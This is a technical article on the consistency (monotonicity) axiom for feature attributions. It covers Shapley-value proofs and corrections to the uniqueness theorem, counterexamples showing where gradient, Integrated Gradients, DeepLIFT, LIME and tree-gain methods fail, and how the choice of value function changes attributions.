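# Consistency of feature attributions in neural networks: what can be proved, what has only been observed, and which design choices matter

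## What the consistency axiom says

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as a patient's temperature, an applicant's income or a pixel in an image. An attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative number for how much it contributed to the output. If a lending model scores one applicant at 0.8 and a typical applicant at 0.5, the attributions might be +0.4 for income and −0.1 for existing debt, which add up to the 0.3 difference.

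In a linear model, credit for a prediction is easy to divide because each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its value and a typical value. Neural networks combine their inputs in ways that rule out this simple calculation. When two features matter only together, there is no obvious way to split the credit, and different methods split it differently. Researchers have therefore proposed axioms, or properties that a reasonable split should have, and worked out which methods satisfy them. One of these axioms, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

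The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, called it monotonicity, meaning that a player who adds at least as much as before to every possible team should not receive a smaller share. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the principle to machine learning, treating features as the players.

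### Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

Let $f$ be a model with $d$ input features, numbered $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$, and let $x$ be an input whose prediction $f(x)$ we want to explain. Contributions are measured relative to a baseline $b$, a reference input whose values stand in for absent features. Common choices are all zeros or the average over the data.

A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features that count as present while the rest count as absent. The value function $v_f$ gives the model's output for each coalition, and so defines what "absent" means. The simplest one keeps the values of $x$ for the features in $S$ and takes the values of $b$ for all others:

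$$v_f(S) = f(x_S, b_{N \setminus S}).$$

With no features present the result is $f(b)$, and with all present it is $f(x)$. Other value functions average over many reference inputs, and the choice of value function can change the attributions.

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain it is the change in the value function when $i$ joins, $v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S)$. A feature usually has a different marginal contribution to each coalition, because its effect depends on what else is present. The Shapley value, which bears the name of the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a weighted average of them all:

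$$\phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S)\bigr].$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weights by supposing that the features arrive one at a time in random order. The weight on $S$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $i$. With two features, each of the two coalitions gets weight 1/2. With three, the empty coalition and the pair get 1/3 each, and the two single-feature coalitions get 1/6 each. The Shapley value is thus the average of a feature's marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could arrive.

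### The three axioms in formal terms

Lundberg and Lee consider additive explanations, which consist of a constant $\phi_0$ plus one number $\phi_i$ for each feature that is present. They write $x'_i = 1$ if the input $x$ has feature $i$ and $x'_i = 0$ if the feature is missing, for instance because a measurement failed. They then list three properties.

Local accuracy: the attributions and the constant add up to the prediction,

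$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i\, x'_i.$$

Missingness: a feature that the input lacks gets nothing,

$$x'_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0.$$

Consistency: for any two models $f$ and $f'$, if

$$v_{f'}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{f'}(S) \;\ge\; v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},$$

then $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$.

The 2017 paper contains two slips, which van Batenburg (2025) corrects in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. One is in the Shapley formula in Lundberg and Lee's main theorem, which sums over coalitions that already contain feature $i$ but uses the weights for coalitions without it. In van Batenburg's three-feature example, where one feature is missing, the printed formula gives attributions that add up to 1 instead of 2. The formula given above, which also appears earlier in Lundberg and Lee's paper, has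 the right weights.

The other slip is that Lundberg and Lee impose the consistency inequality on all coalitions, including those that contain features the input lacks. Van Batenburg objects that such features are supposed to be irrelevant, and restricts the condition to coalitions of features the input has. The two versions are the same when the input has every feature.

### A worked example

Let $x = (1,1)$, let the baseline be $(0,0)$, and compare two models:

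$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad f'(x_1,x_2) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2.$$

The second model puts more weight on $x_1$ alone and keeps the interaction as it was.

| | $f$ | $f'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty coalition | 0 | 0 |
| Value of {1} | 1 | 2 |
| Value of {2} | 0 | 0 |
| Value of {1, 2} | 2 | 3 |
| $x_1$ joins the empty coalition | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ joins {2} | 2 | 3 |
| $x_2$ joins the empty coalition | 0 | 0 |
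| $x_2$ joins {1} | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The marginal contribution of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2 when it arrives first and from 2 to 3 when it arrives second. These are the only two coalitions it can join, so the axiom's condition holds and a consistent rule cannot lower the attribution of $x_1$. Its Shapley value rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The marginal contributions of $x_2$ do not change, so the inequality holds in both directions and a consistent rule must give $x_2$ the same attribution in both models, as the Shapley value does.

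Some widely used methods fail this requirement. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrate this with two decision trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Model A outputs a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. A quarter of the patients fall in each of the four groups, and when a feature is absent from a coalition, the model's output is averaged over patients with and without that symptom. For a patient with both symptoms, the marginal contribution of cough is larger in model B in every coalition. It is 20 in model A and 25 in model B when fever is absent from the coalition, and 40 and 45 when fever is present.

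The Saabas method, a standard way to explain a single prediction of a tree, follows the patient's path from the root and credits each change in the expected output to the feature on which the tree splits at that point. Model A splits on fever first, so cough gets an attribution of 40 from the second step, where the expected output rises from 40 to 80. Model B splits on cough first, so cough gets an attribution of 25 from the first step, where the expected output rises from 25 to 50. Cough has more influence in Model B, but its Saabas attribution is 15 lower. Its Shapley value is higher, at 35 compared with 30 in Model A. Lundberg and colleagues find the same reversal in two popular scores for a feature's importance over a whole dataset, gain (the total reduction in error from the feature's splits) and split count (the number of times the tree splits on it).

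### What the axiom quantifies over

The axiom compares two models at one input, with one baseline and one value function. It does not restrict how the attributions for two patients relate, or how attributions change with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the baseline's effect using the product $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets 1/2. With baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct for their baselines, and the axiom gives no basis for choosing between them.

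The two models can be any two functions of the same features. For example, $f$ and $f'$ may be a network before and after retraining, two unrelated networks, or two class scores of a single network.

The condition must also hold for every coalition. For a network with 64 input features, that means $2^{63}$ (about nine billion billion) inequalities for each feature. If even one of them is reversed, the axiom imposes nothing. For example, suppose $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ is replaced by $h = 3x_1 - 2x_1x_2$, with the same input and baseline. The marginal contribution of $x_1$ to the empty coalition rises from 1 to 3, but its contribution to {2} falls from 2 to 1. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 1.5 to 2. A rule that always adds $x_2$ first and credits $x_1$ with whatever it adds afterwards is also consistent, because the attribution it gives each feature is one of that feature's marginal contributions.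 Under that rule, the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1. Two consistent rules can therefore disagree about whether a feature became more important.

If a feature contributes more in one trained network than in another for some subsets of the other features but less for other subsets, the consistency axiom does not apply. A drop in the feature's attribution then does not violate the axiom, and a rise is not evidence of consistency. A test on real networks therefore has to establish that the axiom's condition holds before it can count the outcome.

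People often want to compare two features within one model, which the axiom alone does not cover. Lundberg and colleagues argue that without consistency such comparisons are meaningless, because a feature with a large attribution might matter less than one with a small attribution. In model B, the Saabas method gives fever 40 and cough 25, although cough has the larger marginal contribution at each step. Ruling this out in general also requires symmetry, the assumption that an attribution rule does not depend on how the features are labeled. One can then swap the two features' roles in a copy of the model and apply consistency to the original and the copy.

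### Other uses of the word

Much of the literature on evaluating explanations uses "consistency" in a different sense from the axiom. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review, defines it as identical inputs having identical explanations. This includes determinism, where a method gives the same answer on every run, and implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with the same outputs on all inputs get the same explanations. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adopts this definition and measures consistency by recomputing attributions with different random seeds.

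Other researchers compare copies of a network that differ only in their training. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) defines the consistency of an explanation method as one minus the average difference between the explanations it gives for such copies. In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) trained each of their time-series classifiers five times from different random starting points and compared the attributions. They also compared different attribution methods on the same network and found average cosine similarities (1 means the same direction) between 0.65 and 0.90, depending on the model and dataset. They describe both comparisons in terms of consistency.

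Consistency can also mean that repeated runs of an attribution method on the same network give similar explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, calls this "setup consistency". It matters in practice because many methods sample coalitions at random, so their results can vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values, gave substantially different explanations of one credit refusal that the model made with high confidence.

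None of these properties is the consistency axiom. For example, suppose a rule divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline output equally among all features. It gives the same answer on every run and for any two networks that compute the same function, but it violates the axiom. At $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, it gives the first feature an attribution of 1 for $x_1 + x_2$ but only 0.5 for $x_1$ alone, even though that feature contributes exactly 1 to every coalition in both models.

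*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reviews earlier findings that Shapley-based attributions shift when researchers retrain the same architecture with a new random seed. Retraining produces a different function, and a consistent rule may well assign it different attributions. The axiom forces two networks to have equal attributions only when all their marginal contributions agree.

### Three kinds of claim

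A statement that attributions "are consistent" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Consistency can be a claim about a rule, meaning that the rule satisfies the axiom for every pair of networks, whatever their architecture or weights. Only a proof can establish this, and a single counterexample refutes it, as the two trees do for the Saabas method. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom because it is an average of marginal contributions with positive weights, so if none of them falls, the average cannot fall. Young proved that it is the only consistent rule that is also symmetric and distributes the whole total. These proofs cover only exact values, so estimates from a random sample of coalitions can still come out in the wrong order.

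It can be a claim about an architecture that computes an attribution as part of making its prediction. The claim is then that this built-in attribution satisfies the axiom for any weights that training might produce. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) is an example. Its internal units represent the joint effects of sets of features, and dividing each joint effect equally among the members of its set yields the Shapley values. In the model $x_1 + x_1x_2$ above, $x_1$ gets 1 for its own effect and half of the interaction, which makes 1.5. The paper includes a proof that the network computes exact Shapley values in the same single forward pass that produces the prediction. The attributions are therefore consistent relative to the value function the network defines.

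A consistency claim can also be limited to the attributions computed for particular trained networks on particular inputs. Terejanu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) make such a claim in *Explainable Deep Modeling of Tabular Data using TableGraphNet*. Their network has a built-in attribution that satisfies local accuracy and missingness by design, but they state that they have no theoretical guarantee of consistency. They checked it numerically on images of handwritten digits, using the network's scores for two different digits as the two models. With ordinary training, 86% of the checked conditions held, compared with 96% under masked training, in which the network learns from inputs with randomly chosen features removed. These figures come from a handful of networks on one small dataset. Even a perfect score would not prove consistency for other weights or inputs, though one confirmed violation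 would be enough to refute a guarantee for the whole architecture.

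## Proofs that an attribution rule is consistent for every network

For the Shapley value, the proof that it is consistent for every network takes two lines. Write $w_S = |S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$ for the weight on coalition $S$, and $\Delta_i f(S) = v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S)$ for the marginal contribution of feature $i$. For any two models $f$ and $f'$ that meet the axiom's condition,

$$\phi_i(f',x) - \phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\bigl[\Delta_i f'(S) - \Delta_i f(S)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0,$$

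because every weight is positive and the condition makes every bracket zero or more.

The argument depends only on a model's coalition values, so it covers networks of any size, architecture or training history. It requires the coalition weights to be the same for both models, but any other fixed set of non-negative weights also gives a consistent rule. For example, the Banzhaf value, an alternative from game theory, puts equal weight on every coalition. It is consistent but not locally accurate. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with baseline zero, it gives each feature 1/4, so the attributions add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

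### The uniqueness theorem

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only one of these consistent rules that also satisfies efficiency and symmetry. Efficiency, the game-theoretic form of local accuracy, means that the shares add up to the total gain, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry means that two players get equal shares if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's value.

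The proof breaks a value function into joint effects. For each non-empty set $T$ of features, let $u_T(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$, and 0 otherwise. As Sarpong and Commey note, these functions form a basis, so every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum $\sum_T c_T u_T$ with exactly one choice of coefficients. Young's argument is an induction on the number of non-zero coefficients:

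1. If there are none, all features are interchangeable and their attributions add up to zero, so each gets zero.
2. Otherwise, suppose that some set $T$ with a non-zero coefficient does not contain feature $i$. Deleting the term $c_T u_T$ leaves every marginal contribution of $i$ unchanged, so by consistency its attribution stays the same. The shorter sum already has the Shapley value as its only solution, which settles feature $i$.
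3. The features still unsettled belong to every remaining set. They are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total.

At $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, the model $x_1 + x_1x_2$ from the worked example has two terms, $u_{\{1\}}$ and $u_{\{1,2\}}$. The first term does not involve feature 2, so feature 2's attribution is the same as in the model $x_1x_2$ alone, where symmetry and efficiency give each feature 0.5. Feature 1 gets the remainder, $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The three properties therefore determine both attributions without the Shapley formula.

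Van Batenburg supplies the steps needed to apply the theorem to machine learning. A model and an input define a game, $v_f(S) - v_f(\emptyset)$. For the theorem to apply, every game must also come from some model. This is possible if the $2^d$ masked inputs are all different, because a model can then take any value at each of them. The uniqueness result therefore concerns rules that apply to all functions. Within a narrow class of models, rules with different definitions can coincide. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that four popular methods give exact Shapley values for linear models with a zero baseline. Three of them, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, are inconsistent once the model is nonlinear.

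### Why symmetry is necessary

Lundberg and Lee state the theorem with only local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They argue in their supplement that symmetry need not be a separate requirement because consistency implies it. Van Batenburg refutes this with a rule that is consistent but not symmetric. The rule removes the features one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the drop in output it causes.

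Consider a rule that removes features in a fixed order and attributes to each feature the drop in value when it is removed. Take two features with coalition values 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for each feature alone and 3 for both. Removing feature 1 first lowers the value from 3 to 1, so feature 1 gets 2. Removing feature 2 then lowers it from 1 to 0, so feature 2 gets 1. For any model, the drops add up to the difference between the full input's value and the baseline's, so the rule is locally accurate. Missing features get zero by definition. The rule is consistent because each attribution is a single marginal contribution. Yet the two features are interchangeable and receive different amounts, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Lundberg and Lee's proof goes wrong where it swaps the roles of two features and assumes that their attributions swap too, which is the symmetry property.

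Without symmetry, this rule is one of infinitely many counterexamples, because any probability distribution over orders gives a rule that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

Symmetry must be restricted to features the input has. Suppose the input has feature 1 but lacks feature 2, and the coalition values are 0 for the empty set, 1 for each feature alone and 2 for both. By missingness, feature 2 gets an attribution of 0. If symmetry also applied to missing features, feature 1 would get 0 too, which violates local accuracy because the prediction is 1 above the baseline. Van Batenburg shows in this way that no rule could then satisfy all the properties. The corrected theorem is that the Shapley value is the only rule with local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency, where symmetry and consistency apply only to features the input has.

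The error has spread to later work. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states uniqueness from completeness and consistency alone, and Sarpong and Commey repeat Lundberg and Lee's version in 2026, after van Batenburg's correction. The error matters in practice because Lundberg and Lee infer from it that any method other than the Shapley value violates local accuracy or consistency. Under the corrected theorem, such a method may instead treat interchangeable features unequally.

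How natural symmetry seems to people can partly be tested. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants the tree in which fever and cough together raise a patient's risk from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was to divide them equally. Some participants gave more to the symptom that the tree tests first, and fewer gave more to the other. The study used only one symmetrical tree, so it supports symmetry but does not test consistency.

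### Marginality

If feature $i$'s marginal contribution to each coalition is the same in $f$ and $f'$, the axiom's inequality holds in both directions, as it did for $x_2$ in the worked example, so the two attributions must be equal. Step 2 of Young's proof relies on this property, called marginality.

With a single baseline $b$, the coalition values are the model's outputs at the $2^d$ inputs that mix values of $x$ and $b$. These inputs are the corners of a box with $x$ and $b$ at opposite corners. Marginality implies that if two networks agree at every corner, a consistent rule must give them the same attributions, even if they differ inside the box or their layers are arranged differently. Any rule whose result depends on the slope of the function or on the activity of hidden units may therefore be inconsistent. The counterexamples below are original calculations that a reader can check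 by hand, unless the text credits a source.

### Gradient times input

The gradient of a network is the slope of its output with respect to each input. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives the correct attributions for a linear model with a zero baseline.

Suppose a model has one feature, with $x = 2$ and baseline 0. The model $0.1x$ rises from 0 to 0.2, so the feature's only marginal contribution is 0.2. The slope is 0.1, and the attribution is also 0.2. The model $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, a network with one hidden unit, rises from 0 to 1, so the marginal contribution is five times as large. But this function is flat above $x = 1$, so its slope at $x = 2$ is zero and the attribution falls to 0, which violates consistency.

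The one-unit network comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which uses it to show that gradients violate a weaker requirement called sensitivity. Under this requirement, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. Instead of taking the slope only at the input, the method averages it along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

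$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f,x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. They depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it. In the one-unit example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the feature gets $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals $f(x) - f(b)$.

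With two features the method can still break marginality. Compare $x_1x_2$ with $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$. Both equal 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so all their marginal contributions agree. At the point $(t,t)$ on the line, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $t$ in one model and $t^2$ in the other:

$$\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13.$$

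Integrated Gradients attributes 1/2 to $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ and 1/3 in $x_1x_2^2$, but a consistent rule would have to give $x_1$ the same amount in both. In $1.2x_1x_2^2$, $x_1$ contributes more when $x_2$ is present than it does in $x_1x_2$ (1.2 instead of 1), but it gets a smaller attribution (0.4 instead of 0.5).

It is debatable whether this is a defect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider the product of $x_1^{100}$ and $x_2$. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, since neither feature has any effect without the other. Integrated Gradients divides credit in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive given the function's structure. The choice depends on whether the model's behavior between the baseline and the input should count.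 Consistency rules out counting it, because its condition depends only on the model's values at the corners.

### The monotonicity that Integrated Gradients satisfies

Integrated Gradients satisfies a different monotonicity property, which refers to slopes. Dividing the definition by $x_i - b_i$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(f,x)}{x_i-b_i} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt,$$

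which is the average slope along the line. If the slope with respect to $x_i$ is at least as large in $g$ as in $f$ at every point of the line, the average is too. The feature's attribution per unit of change in its value therefore cannot be smaller in $g$. Working per unit keeps the statement correct when the feature's value lies below its baseline.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version of the axiom applies only when the slopes are ordered throughout the box, not just on the line, which makes it easier to satisfy. In the example above, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$ in one model and $x_2^2$ in the other. Since $x_2 \ge x_2^2$ between 0 and 1, the axiom requires $x_1$ to get at least as much attribution in $x_1x_2$ as in the other model, and it does.

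The Shapley value also satisfies this axiom, because each marginal contribution is the integral of the slope along one edge of the box. Integrated Gradients is set apart by a stronger version, symmetric monotonicity, which also compares different features. If the slope of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ never exceeds the slope of $g$ with respect to $x_j$, then $x_i$ must not receive more attribution per unit of input change under $f$ than $x_j$ does under $g$.

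For example, let $f = g = (x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline zero. The slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere, so the two features must get the same attribution per unit. Integrated Gradients gives them 16 and 48, which is 16 per unit for both. The Shapley values are 19 and 45, which is 19 per unit for $x_1$ and 15 for $x_2$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for smooth functions that equal their own Taylor series, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

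- completeness, which is local accuracy measured from the baseline;
- dummy, which gives zero to a feature that the function ignores;
- linearity, which makes the attributions for a weighted sum of models the weighted sum of their attributions;
- symmetric monotonicity.

Networks with rectified linear units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for a weighted sum $z$, have kinks where the slope does not exist. Two versions of the result have been proved for these networks. One also requires that no attribution be negative when the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The other replaces slopes with small finite differences. Both apply only where the integral exists, which excludes cases such as $\max(x_1,x_2)$ along the diagonal.

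Their other characterizations use different axioms. One assumes that the method follows a single path from baseline to input, along which no feature reverses direction. It then requires that interchangeable features be treated equally and that attributions not depend on units of measurement, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Another requires that each feature get credit in proportion to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. A third starts from the division by exponents.

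These results also repair an earlier uniqueness claim. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features equally. Later work found other paths that also do this, which are straight whenever two features share the same values and baselines but bend otherwise. As with the Shapley value, the method stayed the same, but the axioms used to justify it had to change.

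### Gain-based importance in tree models

Consistency first became prominent through work on decision trees. Lundberg and Lee noted in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) that three widely used packages, XGBoost, scikit-learn and gbm, measured a feature's importance over a dataset by default with gain, the error reduction from that feature's splits. Their example was the same pair of fever-and-cough trees, with every patient's true outcome equal to the tree's prediction.

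Under those assumptions, we can calculate the figures by hand. We define the value of a coalition as the reduction in mean squared error from knowing its features.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from knowing cough alone | 400 | 625 |
| Further reduction from cough once fever is known | 800 | 1,025 |
| Gain of cough | 800 | 625 |
| Shapley value of cough | 600 | 825 |
| Reduction from knowing fever alone | 400 | 400 |
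| Further reduction from fever once cough is known | 800 | 800 |
| Gain of fever | 400 | 800 |
| Shapley value of fever | 600 | 600 |

Both marginal contributions of cough rise from model A to model B, yet its gain falls from 800 to 625. Fever's marginal contributions do not change, but its gain doubles, which also violates marginality. This happens because model A splits on fever first and model B on cough first, and the feature that comes second gets credit for the interaction.

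Gain and the Saabas method are inconsistent because the order in which they add features changes with the model. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the Saabas method's failure to its use of a single order, but van Batenburg's rule also uses a single order and is consistent. If gain were always computed with fever first, cough would get 800 in model A and 1,025 in model B, as consistency requires. But each tree sets its own order, so the weights on the marginal contributions differ between the two models and the two-line proof does not apply. A developer who retrains a tree can therefore see a feature's gain fall only because the new tree tests that feature earlier.

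### The axiom-by-method table

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey includes a table showing which axioms each attribution method satisfies. The table marks exact Shapley values as consistent but leaves the consistency column blank for every path, gradient and perturbation method, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME. According to the table's key, a blank means that the method does not satisfy the axiom in general. The survey's appendix justifies many entries but gives no reason for these blanks, and Sarpong and Commey describe the table as their own reading of each method.

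Two networks with a single unit each are enough to check several of them:

$$p(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 3), \qquad q(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; x_1 + \tfrac13 x_2 - 1\bigr).$$

At $x = (1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the two networks each output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Every marginal contribution is therefore the same in the two networks, so a consistent rule must give $x_2$ the same attribution in both.

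| Method | $x_2$ in $p$ | $x_2$ in $q$ | Consistency in the survey's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | satisfied |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | blank |
| Integrated Gradients | 3/4 | 1/2 | blank |
| DeepLIFT | 3/4 | 1/2 | blank |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 3/4 | 1/2 | blank |
| LIME, equal weights and no penalty | 1/2 | 1/2 | blank |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | blank |

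DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline and passes the difference back towards the inputs. Its Rescale rule divides a unit's change in output in proportion to what each input adds to the weighted sum. In $p$, $x_1$ adds 1 and $x_2$ adds 3, so $x_2$ gets 3/4. In $q$, each adds 1, so $x_2$ gets 1/2. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats inputs that raise the sum separately from those that lower it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes both rules as approximations that compute Shapley values for one or two groups of inputs and then divide each group's share proportionally. Both inputs raise the sum here, so RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale, and the blank for DeepLIFT is correct.

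Lundberg and Lee had reached the same verdict on DeepLIFT, but by way of the flawed uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues give more direct evidence, with two networks that compute the same function by different arrangements of units:

$$\max\bigl(0,\, \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\bigr), \qquad \max\bigl(0,\, \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\bigr).$$

At $(3,1)$ with baseline zero, the Rescale rule attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ in the network that subtracts 1 after the inner unit and 2 in the one that subtracts it before. The two networks have the same output for every input, so the rule violates marginality. This result also contradicts an entry elsewhere in Sarpong and Commey's survey, which lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as independent of a network's implementation.

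Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's adaptation of DeepLIFT, computes Shapley values for small components of a network and chains them together. The survey lists Deep SHAP as conditionally consistent and describes it as exact for linear layers combined with rectified linear units and a single baseline. The network $p$ is a counterexample to that description, because Deep SHAP gives $x_2$ an attribution of 3/4 instead of the exact 1/2 if it treats the weighted sum and the $\max$ as separate components. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, this happens because Shapley values do not in general obey a chain rule.

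Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the prediction and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to weight times value. For $p$ and $q$, this basic rule gives the same values as DeepLIFT. Some variants also assign a share to the constant term, and $x_2$ then gets 3 for $p$ and 1 for $q$. The blank is correct in both cases.

LIME needs a separate argument because it uses only coalition values, which are the same for $p$ and $q$. It switches off random sets of features, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, usually giving more weight to coalitions close to the full input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee say only that LIME's usual settings violate "local accuracy and/or consistency", and their caution is justified because whether LIME is consistent depends on the weights.

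If LIME weights all coalitions equally and has no penalty for complexity, each coefficient is the plain average of the feature's marginal contributions, which is the Banzhaf value. This version is consistent but not locally accurate. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, it assigns 1/2 to each feature and fits a constant of −1/4, so the fitted prediction is 3/4 instead of 1.

Other weights can break consistency. For example, a model may compute $x_1x_2$ and ignore a third feature. If all three features are 1, the baseline is zero, and the full coalition is counted twice, the least-squares fit gives the ignored feature 1/24. In a model that always outputs zero, that feature has the same marginal contributions, all zero, but gets an attribution of zero. The blank is therefore right for LIME in general, although some weightings are consistent. Lundberg and Lee derived one that makes the fit return exact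 Shapley values.

The entry for occlusion is wrong. Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop in the output, which is the feature's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. Sarpong and Commey describe it this way too. This is a weighted sum of marginal contributions with one weight equal to 1 and the rest zero, so the two-line proof applies and occlusion is consistent for every network. However, it lacks local accuracy. In $p$, each feature gets 1, and the attributions add up to twice the change in the prediction.

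## Results on what a consistent attribution can still get wrong

A proof of consistency ties a feature's attribution to its marginal contributions, but those depend on the value function, the rule for what happens when a feature is absent. Each value function therefore has its own consistent attribution for the same network and input. Three are in common use. Write $\bar S$ for the absent features, $b$ for a baseline and $X$ for a random input from the data:

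$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal version fills in the absent features from randomly chosen data points, whatever values the present features have. The conditional version averages only over data points that match $x$ on the present features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are statistically independent.

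### How an unused feature gets credit

Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$.

| | Single baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty coalition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of {2} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
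| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the conditional version, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1 although the model never reads $x_2$. This does not violate consistency. The model $g = x_2$ has the same conditional coalition values as $f$, so any consistent rule must give the two models the same attributions.

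The marginal version has a different weakness. It evaluates the network at inputs that never occur, such as $(1,-1)$, so its attributions depend on how the network behaves where it had no training data. For example, the model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ makes the same prediction as $f$ on every input in the data, but its marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ are 11 and −10.

The choice of value function can also change the sum of the attributions. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$ and the data are $(0,0)$ half the time and $(1,1)$ half the time. At $(1,1)$, a zero baseline gives each feature 1/2. The marginal and conditional versions both give each feature 1/4, because the average output is already 1/2, which leaves only 1/2 to divide between the features.

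### Arguments for each value function

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue against the conditional version in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of the features. The conditional version, computed from the training data, gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. An auditor who uses the conditional version to check that a model ignores a protected attribute could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

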